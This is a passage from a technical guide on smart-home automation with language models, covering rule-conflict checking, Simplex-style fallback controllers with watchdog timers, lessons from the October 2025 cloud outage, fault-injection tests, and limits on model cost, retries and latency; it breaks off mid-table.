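The original rules in the window example never let the air get fresh, but they would pass a check that the heating never runs while the window is open. Catching this fault requires another kind of property, for example that whenever carbon dioxide passes 1,000 ppm, it eventually falls below 800 ppm. The original rules fail this check and the repaired ones pass. Yu and Liu use a similar property with a limit of 450 ppm, which is barely above the outdoor level and unrealistic while people are in the room.

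The number of states doubles with each added on/off device, so 20 devices have more than a million combinations. Yu and Liu reduce the number of states to check by separating rules that can't affect one another and keeping only the temperatures that the rules mention. Their program found 533 violations in 1,108 published SmartThings apps and IFTTT rules. This figure doesn't show how common faults are in real homes, partly because the researchers randomly connected some devices to the wrong outlets to simulate wiring mistakes.

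*SAFECHAIN* (2019) describes a checker that can verify up to 300 rules within a second, which is fast enough to rerun it whenever a rule changes.

### What the physical description leaves out

To find the window loop, the program needs a description of how an open window cools the room. Yu and Liu entered such effects by hand. In their description, an open window always brings a room to the outdoor temperature in ten minutes, so if it were 0 °C outside, the living room would cool about four times as fast as in the example above.

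These speeds determine which rule runs first. In Yu and Liu's example, a heater turns on below 10 °C and off above 26 °C, and a window in the same room opens above 20 °C. The window opens first, and the cold air may keep the room from reaching 26 °C, which would leave the heater on. If the temperature in the description could jump straight past 26 °C, both rules would run at once and the program would miss the fault.

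An inaccurate description can also cause false alarms. *SAFECHAIN* deals with this by updating a simple description from the home's current state, as often as every second, and predicting only the near future. This works well for a home that is already running, but a check in July could miss a fault that occurs only in January.

People are even harder to describe because they open windows and turn dials whenever they like. Li and colleagues had small, now outdated language models play the residents of a simulated home, using six years of data, and checked whether the residents' actions broke any of ten properties. This method can produce sequences of actions that a programmer wouldn't think of. But the prompt told the simulated residents when to turn on the heater and the humidifier, so they probably behaved more sensibly than real residents would.

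### Asking a language model to find the conflicts

A language model has learned that heaters warm rooms, so it might be able to find conflicts without a hand-written description. Quantrill, Khajehnouri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cracking IoT Security*, using rules for openHAB, an open-source home automation program. They gave zero, one or two worked examples to each of five models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Llama (8 billion and 70 billion parameters). They used one dataset of original rules and another of rules altered to make the conflicts harder to recognise.

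The models showed promise on conflicts involving the rules' actions and conditions. They did much worse when they had to follow a connection across several rules, especially in the altered versions. None was consistently reliable, and their performance varied widely with the type of conflict and the number of examples.

Quantrill and colleagues also ran a symbolic method, which applies fixed logic to the structure of the rules. Its detection remained stable when the rules changed. This is unsurprising, because fixed logic can treat "below 18 °C" and "not 18 °C or above" as the same condition.

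An existing tool, oHIT, produced the reference answers, and people then checked them. If oHIT missed a conflict, the answers might omit it too, which could favour similar methods. All five models are now old, and newer ones may do better. An owner who wants to rely on a newer model should test it on reworded rules as well as the originals.

Quantrill and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. *SmartHomeSecure* (2026) does this for errors in home configuration files: a fixed step detects the errors, and a language model then writes the repair. With three of the four models tested, the system detected the errors in all 100 test files and repaired 87–93% of them. With the fourth, gpt-oss-20b, the repair step returned either nothing or text that the software couldn't read. Even the best model left seven files without a correct repair, so the software needs to check the home's rules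 again after each repair.

### SHACR

*SHACR* (Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan, 2026) gives the language model a graph of the home, a network of facts about its rooms, devices and rules. The graph also records physical effects, such as that a robot vacuum can set off the motion sensor in the hall. In this example, one rule treats any motion in the hall as a sign that someone is home, and another unlocks the front door when someone is home during the day. The graph connects the vacuum to the lock, even though no single rule includes the vacuum, the sensor and the lock.

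SHACR works in four steps:

1. Software retrieves the part of the graph for one apartment, and the language model looks for conflicts.
2. The model explains each conflict and proposes a repair from a fixed list, such as adding a condition. It may not delete rules or devices.
3. The user approves or rejects the repair. The software is designed so that the model cannot apply one without approval.
4. Fixed code applies the repair to the graph and checks the two rules again.

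Marghalani and colleagues tested the system on 203 rules in 70 simulated apartments. Of these, 88 rules were involved in a conflict and 115 were not. They used Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, with and without the graph, and also rebuilt an earlier checker that uses fixed rules:

| Method | Conflicting rules found (of 88) | False alarms (of 115) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier fixed checker | 38 | 14 |
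| Model with rule text only | 42 | 14 |
| Model with rule text and seven examples | 53 | 19 |
| SHACR | 70 | 20 |
| SHACR with seven examples | 79 | 0 |

The graph reduced total errors from 60 to 38 when no examples were given. Marghalani and colleagues conclude that structured knowledge matters more than the choice of model or prompt. But the model without the graph had only the text of the rules and lacked facts such as which plug powered the camera. Giving it the same facts in ordinary sentences might have helped as much, and the experiment didn't test this.

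The result of zero false alarms is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers chose four of the seven examples to correct the kinds of false alarm that SHACR had raised on the same 203 rules. They acknowledge that the perfect score is probably optimistic for real homes.

Without examples, SHACR found 89% of direct contradictions, 77% of conflicts that passed through a chain of devices, and 52% of conflicts that passed through a physical condition such as temperature or air quality. A loop between a heater and a window is in the last group, so SHACR would miss about half of such faults.

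The check after a repair has a more serious gap, because it tests only whether the two original rules directly contradict each other. Suppose one rule turns on a heater and another opens a window when the room gets warm. These rules control different devices, so the repair would pass the check even if it did nothing. Marghalani and colleagues report no success rate for repairs, and the repairs changed the graph of a simulated home, not the rules in a real one.

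SHACR's graph would still be useful with a stronger check. Fixed code could use it to find direct contradictions and search for violations of the most serious properties. The language model could suggest missing physical effects and explain the results. Someone who knows the home would have to confirm the graph, because the rules don't show which plug powers the camera.

### Putting a new rule into service

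Before a new rule runs, the owner can test it on last winter's sensor readings to see when it would have acted. This can reveal a wrong time or a threshold that the room crosses 50 times a day. The test can't show the rule's full effect, because the recorded temperatures came from a home without the rule.

The software should also use fixed code to describe the stored rule to the resident in words, including its units and when it ends. Jang describes a request with a threshold of "25 degrees" in a home whose display used Fahrenheit. The AI proposed converting the number to 77, but the developers decided that a number without a unit should follow the device's specification. If the description says "25 °C" instead of "25 degrees", the resident can see whether the unit is wrong.

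Each time the rule runs, its commands should pass through the same validator as any other command. Moving a sensor, replacing a heater or plugging a camera into another outlet can create a conflict even when no rule has changed, so these changes should also trigger a new check. Temporary rules need an end date, so that a rule that keeps the spare room warm for a visiting grandparent, for example, stops when the visit ends.

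## Building a fallback that works without the model

A validator can only check a command it receives. If the internet connection fails or the model takes too long, no command arrives in time, but the heating still has to be controlled. A fallback controller is a simple, predictable controller that takes over when the model is late, absent or wrong.

Neubauer and colleagues include a fallback in their minimum package. They also criticise designs in which a model advises another controller but nobody has specified what happens when the model fails. In their view, a design should state what the fallback does and when the system bypasses the model.

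### The Simplex architecture

Engineers worked on this problem long before language models existed. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) presented the Simplex architecture as a way for factories to install new control software without risking a shutdown. They described a line manager who refused a tested improvement because the last change to the code had stopped the whole process and cost thousands of dollars.

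Simplex has three parts. A complex controller performs well, but nobody has proved it safe. A safety controller does a simpler job that engineers can verify. A decision module monitors the equipment and chooses which controller's commands reach it. In a building, the language model would be the complex controller, a thermostat with a fixed schedule could be the safety controller, and a short program on the local hub would be the decision module.

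Engineers call Simplex and similar methods runtime assurance. The safety controller can be far less capable than the one it replaces. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. Its safety controller performs one fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with the example of sorting a list. A fast program that nobody can verify sorts the list within a time limit, and a simple check tests whether the result is in order. If the program is late or its result is wrong, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead. The final list is correct however the fast program works, and Sha notes that even a person could replace that program.

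A heating command is harder to check, because no program can confirm that 21 °C is the correct target. Sha's solution is to check whether the safety controller could still recover after the command. If it could, the command goes ahead, even if a better one exists. The Boeing 777 follows this principle. Its sophisticated flight software should keep the aircraft within conditions that a simpler controller, based on the older 747's, can handle.

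Sha and colleagues demonstrated Simplex on a computer that balanced an upside-down pendulum. They invited the audience to put bugs into the control software and reported that the bugs could not make the balancing worse. For a version with three computers, they also proved that the system takes control away from a faulty controller within two sampling periods of the fault becoming detectable.

Researchers disagree about how easily Simplex carries over to language models. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) adopts it directly, letting the model propose actions but making its authority to carry them out depend on checks during operation. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) is more cautious, because faulty reasoning differs from the hardware faults and coding errors that engineers usually plan for.

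That objection matters more for some devices than for others. A thermometer shows that a house is getting too cold, whatever caused the model's mistake, but no sensor can detect that unlocking a door was a mistake. The confirmation step has to prevent that one.

Simplex also assumes that the safety controller still works. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how equipment behaves, so a safety controller designed for the intact equipment may no longer suit it. For example, a thermostat can't heat a house if the boiler is broken.

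A second copy of the language model would be a poor safety controller because copying software does not protect against errors in its design, as Sha and colleagues note. A model from another provider could cover an outage, but nobody would have verified that one either. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace advance proof of the backup's safety. This method suits complicated backups, such as those that keep groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding, but a thermostat is a better backup for a home.

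### The October 2025 cloud outage

On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power to other companies, disabled devices in many homes. OPB's *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services* (2025) reported complaints that Ring doorbell cameras and Alexa speakers weren't working.

Some Eight Sleep beds, whose temperature depends on a program in the cloud, failed too. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1243*, owners reportedly lost control of their beds, which stayed at their previous settings. 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People’s $2,700 Smartbeds* described some beds with the heat blasting and others stuck in a sitting position. One woman had to unplug hers. Mugglehead quoted an owner who woke up sweating at 3 a.m. and found that the buttons on the side of the bed didn't work either. These reports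 don't show how many beds failed. The program isn't a language model, but a home that relies on a language model in the cloud could lose its controller in the same way.

Two days later, Eight Sleep announced a backup mode. The company's *Making the Pod outage-proof* explains that the mode starts after five minutes without Wi-Fi. The owner's phone then connects directly to the bed over Bluetooth and can turn it off, change its temperature or lay it flat. This would have helped the owners who woke up. A bed should also return to a safe temperature by itself, because some people will sleep through the failure.

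Amazon Web Services' *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the disruption to a program that updated the internet addresses of a database service. Several copies of the program were running at once. One copy checked that its plan for the addresses was newer than the current one, then fell far behind while another copy applied a much newer plan. The slow copy overwrote the newer plan with its old one, and a clean-up program then deleted the old plan, which left the service with no addresses. The software couldn't repair this, so engineers had to fix it manually. The whole disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours.

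### Deadlines, sensors and the switching rule

Suppose a model chooses the target temperature for an occupied room every 15 minutes. This program could run once a minute on the thermostat or a local hub:

```
readings_ok = every needed reading is recent and plausible

if mode is MODEL:
    if no valid decision has arrived for 20 minutes
       or not readings_ok
       or the room is below 17 or above 25 °C:
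        mode = FALLBACK

else if FALLBACK has lasted at least 60 minutes
   and readings_ok
   and the room is between 18 and 24 °C
   and the last 4 trial decisions were valid and on time:
    mode = MODEL

if mode is FALLBACK: apply the fallback action
```

Each decision needs an expiry time, such as 20 minutes after the sensor readings it is based on. If a decision based on noon readings arrives at 12:40, the hub should discard it. The hub must check the expiry time immediately before it applies the decision. Amazon's slow program checked only at the start, so its check was out of date by the time it acted.

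The **watchdog timer** starts the fallback when its countdown, here 20 minutes, reaches zero. Only a valid decision resets it. A signal that the model is still running isn't enough, because a running system can still give invalid answers. Amazon's engineers had designed its customer support site to bypass an account system that failed to respond. During the outage, the account system responded with invalid answers, and the site locked out legitimate customers.

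The timer and the fallback should run on different hardware from the model. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) warns that if all the parts of a Simplex system share an operating system, one crash can stop the safety controller as well. A model on a home computer could also take so much processing time that the fallback runs late. A thermostat with its own processor avoids both problems.

The program checks each reading's age, but a broken sensor can keep sending the same number with a new timestamp, so the program should also check whether the readings change as expected. If a well-insulated house is at 20 °C, the air outside is at −5 °C and the heating is off, the indoor temperature should fall by about 1.8 °C in three hours. A reading that hasn't changed is probably wrong. A sensor that always reads 5 °C too high would pass this test, so the room needs a second sensor for comparison.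 If no reading is trustworthy, the fallback can run the heating for a fixed part of each hour and alert someone.

**The switching rule.** The fallback must take over while it can still prevent harm. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to set the safety margin:

margin = fastest possible change × time between checks

With a time constant of 40 hours, the house above cools by at most 25/40, or 0.625 °C an hour, so a check every minute needs a margin of only about 0.01 °C. A duct heater without airflow might gain 1 °C a second, which would require a margin of 60 °C. This program would react too late, so the heater still needs its airflow switch.

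**Handing control back.** Returning control to the model too early can make the system switch back and forth. During the Amazon outage, automatic health checks alternated between pass and fail, so the software repeatedly removed working equipment and restored it. The extra work slowed the checks, and engineers eventually turned off part of the automatic switching. The program above prevents this by staying in fallback for a minimum time and using a narrower temperature range for returning to the model than for leaving it.

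The idea of trial decisions comes from the way Sha and colleagues replace one controller with another. The new controller receives live data and computes commands, but the system only monitors these commands, without carrying them out, until they settle. After an outage, the hub should also delete old commands still waiting to run and tell the model what happened during the outage.

The waiting times here are judgements that an owner should test. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, reports that researchers have barely analysed whether a system stays stable when a model's output makes it switch modes.

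### When keeping the last command is safe

The easiest fallback is to leave every device as it was. This works for a thermostat with a reasonable target, but not after a command like "turn on the heating element", because the element keeps heating until another command stops it. This is another reason for the model to set targets and leave the switching to local controllers. The survey also favours having a model adjust a certified controller's settings within limits.

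Temporary commands need an end time that the device stores locally. If the model unlocks a door for a delivery and must send a second command to relock it five minutes later, an outage in between leaves the door unlocked. The lock should instead receive "unlock for five minutes" as one command.

These defaults would suit many ordinary homes:

| Device | What it does without the model | Main exception |
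|---|---|---|
| Heating | Holds the last approved target for two hours, then follows a fixed schedule that never goes below 12 °C | A frail resident needs a higher minimum |
| Ventilation | Runs at a fixed minimum rate or follows a local carbon dioxide sensor | The fire panel can stop it |
| Outside door lock | Stays as it is and completes any timed relocking | People inside can always open it by hand |
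| Lighting | Stays as it is and obeys the wall switches | Stairs and escape routes stay lit |
| Water heater | Heats to the approved temperature under its own thermostat | The cut-out can always stop it |

Some products already work this way. Siemens says that one of its thermostats stays in "Comfort" mode if it lacks a network connection or the current time. This may waste energy in an empty home, but it avoids leaving anyone cold. Google says that an offline Nest × Yale lock no longer works with the app but still accepts a code on its keypad.

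Locks are difficult because a fire and a burglary call for opposite defaults when the power fails. Unlocking the door lets people escape, but a burglar could then cut the power to get in, while keeping it locked could trap the residents. The usual answer is to keep the door locked from the outside and fit a mechanical handle that always opens it from the inside.

A door handle that always opens isn't suitable everywhere. In a care home, it could let a confused resident walk out at night. Staff there have to watch the door, and the fire alarm must release any electric lock directly.

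Ventilation has a similar conflict. Fresh air is a good default until there is smoke, either in the building or from a wildfire outside. The fallback therefore needs smoke sensors whose readings reach it without passing through the model or the cloud.

### ThermoLLM's fallback and results

*ThermoLLM*, a paper by researchers at UNSW Sydney and Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, tested a language model with a fallback in a simulated single-floor office with five zones. Every 15 minutes, OpenAI's GPT Sol-6 received current readings, a description of how the zones and equipment were connected, and a record of the last ten steps. It then planned heating and cooling targets for the next 75 minutes. The software applied only the first 15 minutes of each plan, then requested a new one.

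Fixed code accepted heating targets from 12 to 23.25 °C and cooling targets from 23.25 to 30 °C. If the model's reply broke these limits or had the wrong format, a rule-based fallback immediately chose the targets, as it would if the request failed. The software didn't ask the model to try again, which is sensible when replies take about four seconds and the next decision is 15 minutes away.

The tests covered one week in January and one in June in each of three places. The researchers compared ThermoLLM with four other controllers: a fixed seasonal schedule; MB2C, which plans with a learned model of the building; PPO, which learns by trial and error; and DARLIN, a language-model controller that consults research papers. This table gives the share of occupied readings outside the comfort range, which the researchers calculated with a standard formula for how warm people feel:

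| Scenario | Fixed schedule | MB2C | PPO | DARLIN | ThermoLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, January | 61.95% | 19.95% | 31.38% | 12.87% | **5.39%** |
| New York, January | 56.72% | 22.61% | 32.10% | 14.00% | **5.87%** |
| Arizona, January | 21.48% | 13.19% | 15.53% | 14.72% | **9.09%** |
| Chicago, June | **18.18%** | 32.90% | 23.49% | 20.51% | 19.55% |
| New York, June | **19.79%** | 34.43% | 23.97% | 21.88% | 20.84% |
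| Arizona, June | **7.96%** | 26.31% | 10.94% | 13.11% | 9.65% |

ThermoLLM ranked first in all six scenarios when comfort and energy use counted equally. But DARLIN used less energy in New York in June and Arizona in January, and PPO used less in Chicago in January.

ThermoLLM was also more consistent than DARLIN. Over five runs of the same June week in Arizona, ThermoLLM used an average of 304.80 kWh, with a standard deviation of 0.27 kWh, while DARLIN used an average of 335.04 kWh, with a standard deviation of 35.61 kWh. ThermoLLM's comfort violations averaged 9.11%, with a standard deviation of 0.36 percentage points, compared with 11.76% and 2.10 points for DARLIN. These runs don't show how consistent ThermoLLM would be in other weeks or climates.

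The fallback chose the targets in only 0.0744% of decisions, or about three of the 4,032 in six simulated weeks. The model therefore nearly always followed the format and stayed within the limits, but its targets weren't necessarily good. A heating target of 12 °C would have passed the check even in an occupied office in January. The fallback rate also depends on how strict the checks are, and would be zero for a controller with none.

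The rate is also a poor guide to outages, because no request to the model failed during the tests. An interruption as long as Amazon's would prevent the model from making 58 consecutive decisions, and the fallback would have to run the office for a whole working day. The study didn't use a real building, so nobody has seen how people would respond to a day on the fallback.

The fixed schedule was a weak baseline in winter. The paper lists its winter targets as 20 °C for cooling and 23.5 °C for heating, which would make both systems run at once, so the labels are probably swapped. If the heating target was 20 °C, the office was at the cool edge of the comfort range. The average comfort score in Chicago supports this, at −0.479 against a limit of −0.5. A slightly warmer target would probably have prevented many of the violations, though it would have used more energy.

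In June, the same schedule had the fewest comfort violations in all three places but used the most energy. The paper's statement that rule-based control "performs worst across all cases" is therefore wrong about comfort. A fairer test would include a schedule with a better winter target and lower heating in empty rooms. The owner needs such a schedule anyway, because the building will run on it during an outage.

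### Time to freeze and time to take over

Whether a fallback is fast enough depends on how soon harm would occur. Take a house at 20 °C with a time constant of 40 hours and no heating, while the air outside is at −5 °C. Suppose the owner wants to keep it above 5 °C to protect the pipes. The cooling formula from the hazard analysis gives:

t = 40 × ln((20 − (−5)) / (5 − (−5))) = 40 × ln(2.5) ≈ 37 hours

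The program above would notice different failures at different times. In each row, the heating is off from the start:

| Failure | How someone or something notices | Time | House temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model stops replying | The watchdog reaches zero | 21 minutes | 19.8 °C |
| The temperature sensor freezes | Its reading doesn't fall as expected | 3 hours | 18.2 °C |
| The model chooses a permitted but very low target | The room falls below 17 °C | 5 hours | 17.0 °C |
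| The system has no fallback or alarm | The owner returns after a weekend away | 62 hours | 0.3 °C |

The automatic fallback has plenty of time in the first three cases. In the last, the owner leaves at 6 p.m. on Friday and returns at 8 a.m. on Monday, but the house drops below 5 °C early on Sunday. Relying on the owner to turn the heating on is therefore not an adequate fallback for a house that may be empty.

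If the boiler has broken, the fallback can't restore the heat, but it can still send an alert when the house falls below 17 °C. That leaves more than 31 hours to find an engineer or drain the pipes. The alert needs a route that works during an internet failure, such as a mobile connection.

The calculation treats the house as one space at one temperature. Pipes in a loft or an outside wall may freeze while the living room is still well above 5 °C, so the owner should put a sensor near the coldest pipe. A leaky house with a time constant of two hours would reach 5 °C in less than two hours, so the three-hour sensor test would be too slow.

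### Causing failures on purpose

A fallback may sit unused for months, so a fault in it can go unnoticed until the night it has to work. Fault injection means deliberately causing failures to find such weaknesses. The tests below would suit the 15-minute heating controller:

| Fault | How to cause it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud outage | Block the model's address at the router | The fallback starts within 21 minutes |
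| Network failure | Turn off the router | The fallback starts, and wall controls still work |
| Late reply | Hold back a valid reply for 40 minutes | The hub discards it |
| Invalid replies | Return empty or badly formatted text | The watchdog keeps counting down |
| Unsteady connection | Block every second reply | The fallback starts and stays on |
| Frozen sensor | Repeat one reading with new times | The sensor test fails within three hours |
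| Inaccurate sensor | Add 5 °C to every reading | The second sensor disagrees, and the owner gets an alert |
| Power cut | Turn the hub off and on again | No old command runs |

The owner should cut off the internet and the Wi-Fi in separate tests. Fingas (2026) explains in *How to keep your smart home running* that most smart home devices need Wi-Fi, but some communicate through their own hubs and work without the internet. A home that works without the internet may therefore still fail when the Wi-Fi is off.

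The tester should start in a simulator, as with the model's own tests. The first live test can then be in one room on a mild day, with someone next to the manual controls. For each fault, the tester should record when the system detected it, when the fallback took over, how far the temperature moved and when the model regained control. It is also worth testing faults in combination, because a power cut can both stop the router and leave the hub with the wrong time.

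At least one test should last overnight, since a ten-minute test won't show whether the fixed schedule keeps people warm until morning. The tester should watch the reconnection as closely as the failure. When Amazon's database came back, a system that managed its servers had too large a backlog to catch up. Amazon had no established procedure for this, and recovering the system took another three hours.

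The owner should repeat the tests before each heating season and after any change to the model, the hub or the network. A new router, for example, might block the local connection between the hub and the thermostat, and nobody would notice while the cloud was still working.

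## Limiting delay, cost, energy use and equipment wear

A fallback covers the times when the model fails. A model that is working normally can also cause trouble by using too much of something, such as a resident's time, the month's budget or the power available from the main fuse. Each of these resources needs a fixed limit that the model cannot change:

| Resource | Example limit | What enforces it | What happens at the limit |
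|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | 10 seconds for a spoken command, 60 for a new setpoint | Local hub | The hub cancels the request and keeps the current setting |
| Model calls and tokens | 5 calls per request, 1,000 calls and $20 a week | Program that sends the requests | The request ends, or the fallback takes over |
| Network capacity | 80% of the upload speed for cameras | Router | Video quality drops before commands or alarms slow down |
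| Battery | One status check an hour for a lock | Hub and lock | The hub answers from the last reported state |
| Electrical supply | 60 A on a 63 A supply | Load manager at the main panel | The car charger slows down or pauses |
| Equipment life | 10 minutes on and 5 off for a compressor | Heat pump's own controller | The controller delays the start or stop |

These numbers would suit an ordinary home, but the equipment's manual takes precedence.

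Frequently reading a lock's state can drain its battery, which is easy to overlook. Suppose a lock has a 2,000 mAh battery, and each query makes its radio draw 20 mA for half a second. A query every ten seconds would use 24 mAh a day and empty the battery in about 83 days, even if nobody opened the door. The model should normally read the hub's stored copy of the lock's state, and the hub should query the lock again only before an action that depends on that state.

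### What a week of decisions costs

The controller in *ThermoLLM* requests new heating and cooling targets every 15 minutes, or 672 times a week. Each request takes 4.08 seconds on average, less than half a percent of the time between decisions, so delay is not an obstacle for this job, though cost may be.

The paper reports a cost of $13.25 from "seven runs covering six" scenarios, which leaves some doubt about what one run includes. The difference matters for a budget:

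| | If a run is one week | If a run is all six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per run | 672 | 4,032 |
| Cost per decision | $0.0197 | $0.0033 |
| Cost per week | $13.25 | $2.21 |
| Cost per year | $691 | $115 |

The one-week reading is almost certainly right. The text describes the figure as the average cost "per seven-day run", and token prices support this. Yotta Labs (2026), a computing vendor, lists GPT-6 Sol, apparently the model in the experiment, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens from 22 September 2026. At those rates, $0.0033 would buy at most 330 output tokens, even with nothing spent on the prompt. Each reply had to contain 50 temperature targets and a written justification for each of the five zones, which would hardly fit in 330 tokens. $0.0197 would cover a 5,000-token prompt and a reply of about 970 tokens.

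The model's charges are high for a small office. In the June test in Arizona, heating and cooling used about 305 kWh in a week, which would cost $46 at an assumed price of $0.15 per kWh. The model's charges would add 29% to that bill. To pay for itself, the model would have to save 88 kWh a week compared with a controller that costs nothing to run. Hourly decisions would cut the charges to $3.31 a week, but the study didn't test their effect on comfort.

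Neubauer and colleagues cite a similar cost of $0.013–0.032 per call from Liang et al. (2025), whose model suggests adjustments to a physics-based controller. At that rate, 672 calls a week would cost $8.74–21.50, but a model used this way can run far less often. Only five of the 66 studies in the review directly reported the model's cost.

Any such figure needs a date. *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a 2026 post on OpenAI's forum, lists that summer's price changes. Together with the September price, they give these costs for a call with 5,000 input and 1,000 output tokens:

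| Date in 2026 | Model | Cost per call |
|---|---|---|
| Before 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol | $0.055 |
| From 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, promotional price | $0.040 |
| From 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | $0.020 |

Prices can also rise. OpenAI guaranteed the promotional price only until 21 November. If the old price returned, an owner who kept GPT-5.6 because it had passed the building's tests would pay 38% more per call. The software should therefore limit the number of calls as well as the spending.

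### Loops and retries

A controller that makes one call every 15 minutes has a predictable bill. An agent that decides for itself how many tools to call does not. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) explains that the model keeps nothing between calls, so the software sends the whole exchange again at every step. The paper gives the cost of one call as:

C = p_r R + p_w W + p_u U + p_o O

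R is the number of input tokens the provider has already stored, W is the number it stores during this call, U is the number of other input tokens, and O is the number of output tokens. Each p is the price per token of the matching type.

Suppose an exchange starts with 5,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000. After n steps, the software has sent:

5,000n + 1,000 × n(n − 1)/2 tokens

Three steps send 18,000 tokens, while 30 steps send 585,000. Ten times as many steps therefore use more than 32 times as many tokens.

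Yu and colleagues tested SAGE, an agent that plans every request from scratch, and recorded a cost of up to $4.20 for one instruction. Their example of an expensive request was "If there is no one at home, save energy." In *AdaHome*, Lim, Li and Stein (2026) ran a version of SAGE on a small model and found that it could keep looking up what the devices could do without ever operating one. A cap of five calls would prevent both problems, but it would also stop some difficult requests that need more than five, so the owner should base the cap on the number of calls that requests needed in testing.

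Retrying failed requests causes another kind of loop. If an app, a hub and a software library each make up to four attempts, one request can turn into 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts. Only one of the three should be allowed to retry.

That program should also wait longer after each failure, a method called exponential backoff. The wait might start at one second and double each time, up to five minutes. In a one-hour outage, a program that retries every second sends 3,600 requests, while one with this backoff sends 19. Adding a random amount of time to each wait keeps programs in thousands of homes from retrying at the same moment when the service returns.

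Retrying a device command can carry it out twice, because the first attempt may have worked even though the confirmation was lost. Repeating "raise the target by 2 °C" would then raise it by 4 °C. "Set the target to 21 °C" is safe to repeat, and a serial number on each command lets the hub ignore duplicates.

Yu and colleagues' system, IoTGPT, retries commands in a virtual copy of the home. If a command fails there, the software returns the error to the model, which revises only the faulty part. After three to five rounds, the software stops and asks the user.

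### Reusing commands that worked

The cheapest call is one that the software doesn't make. IoTGPT divides each instruction into subtasks and stores them with the device commands that carried them out. "Make the bedroom ready for sleep" might become "adjust air conditioner temperature" and "dim the sleep light". The memory has three levels:

1. **Task.** The software compares a new instruction with earlier ones by meaning. If one is close enough, it reuses the stored list of subtasks.
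2. **Subtask.** If a subtask matches a stored one, the software reuses its commands, with blanks in place of values such as the temperature.
3. **Context.** If the purpose also matches, such as "sleeping", the software fills the blanks with the values it used before, such as 20 °C.

The software calls the model only for the parts that don't match. It also leaves out any stored subtask whose device is unavailable.

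Yu and colleagues tested this on 97 tasks in a virtual home with 26 devices. They ran every task once to fill the memory and then ran reworded versions. With GPT-4o, the second round took 34.44% less time and cost 25.33% less. They attribute the saving to fewer model calls but don't report how many calls the memory avoided.

The test was favourable because IoTGPT had already seen every task, worded differently. The saving would be smaller in a home where people keep asking for new things, but most households repeat their requests. In a separate study with 15 people and three scenarios, the filled memory cut waiting times by 69–76%.

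*ORION* (2026), a system for managing mobile networks, calls a language model only when no stored plan fits or conditions have changed. It made 13,204 model calls for 32,435 decisions.

Reusing a stored command can repeat an earlier mistake. It can also trigger the wrong action, because a comparison by meaning may rate "lock the back door" and "unlock the back door" as very similar. The software should therefore run stored commands through the validator every time and delete them when someone replaces or moves the device. For locks, it should reuse a command only if the new request matches the stored one exactly.

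Prompt caching, in which the provider stores the processed beginning of a prompt, is safer but saves less. The model still runs, so it still responds to current conditions. For GPT-5.6 Sol, stored input costs a tenth of the normal price. To benefit, the software should put fixed instructions and device descriptions first and changing sensor readings last.

### Running a model on a cheap computer

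A local model has no charge per call and keeps household data at home, but it may be slow. Lim and colleagues tested a language model with 3 billion parameters, Llama 3.2, on a computer with a Ryzen 5 processor and 16 GB of memory, a machine that costs about £200–£300. They compared their assistant, AdaHome, with their own versions of three earlier designs running on the same model:

| Assistant | Direct command | Indirect request | Ambiguous request |
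|---|---|---|---|
| AdaHome | 86.7%, 10.5 s | 86.7%, 13.3 s | 88.9%, 14.5 s |
| SAGE | 63.3%, 18.0 s | 67.8%, 17.5 s | 84.4%, 19.2 s |
| Sasha | 56.7%, 15.1 s | 63.3%, 17.5 s | 30.0%, 14.9 s |
| Harmony | 41.1%, 28.8 s | 65.6%, 30.7 s | 92.2%, 32.9 s |

AdaHome first has the model classify each request as direct ("Turn on bedroom light"), indirect ("the room is too hot") or ambiguous ("I want to relax"). For direct requests, it then uses a short prompt without any reasoning. For the others, the model drafts its reasoning in one sentence before writing the device command. Harmony has the model reason about every request, and it turned on something extra for 37.8% of direct requests. AdaHome's only errors on direct requests were omissions.

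Each category had only 30 requests, so a score of 86.7% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Another language model judged the indirect and ambiguous results, though it agreed well with people on a sample of 48.

AdaHome's sorting step, which determines whether the user has to confirm an action, was right only 75.6% of the time. Lim and colleagues consider this harmless because a wrongly sorted request usually still produces the right action. But an ambiguous request that the model sorts as indirect would skip the confirmation, and their examples of sensitive actions include unlocking a door. The need to confirm should depend on the device, which fixed code can check.

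A ten-second delay is too long for a light but acceptable for a thermostat, provided that requests don't pile up. If three residents make ambiguous requests at once and the computer handles one at a time, the last person waits 43 seconds. Better hardware can greatly reduce these delays, as Hewitt's 0.6-second replies on a powerful graphics card showed. A cheaper solution is to match common direct commands to fixed phrases and use the model only for the rest.

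The calls themselves use little electricity. In *ORION*, a typical call used 980 J on the graphics processor, compared with 0.56 J for a decision by a small trained controller. At that rate, 672 calls a week would use 0.18 kWh. A computer that draws 50 W while waiting for requests would use 8.4 kWh over the same week, so its idle power matters much more than the number of calls.

### Cheap schedules that break the power limit

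A model that plans a whole day at once needs far fewer calls. In the home energy study by Jonah and colleagues, all five models planned a day's use of the washing machine, dishwasher and car charger in this way. Their costs and power-limit results show why the cheapest model may be a poor choice:

| Model | Cost per schedule (2026) | Time | Cheapest possible schedule | All conflict tests passed | 9 kW limit kept |
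|---|---|---|---|---|---|
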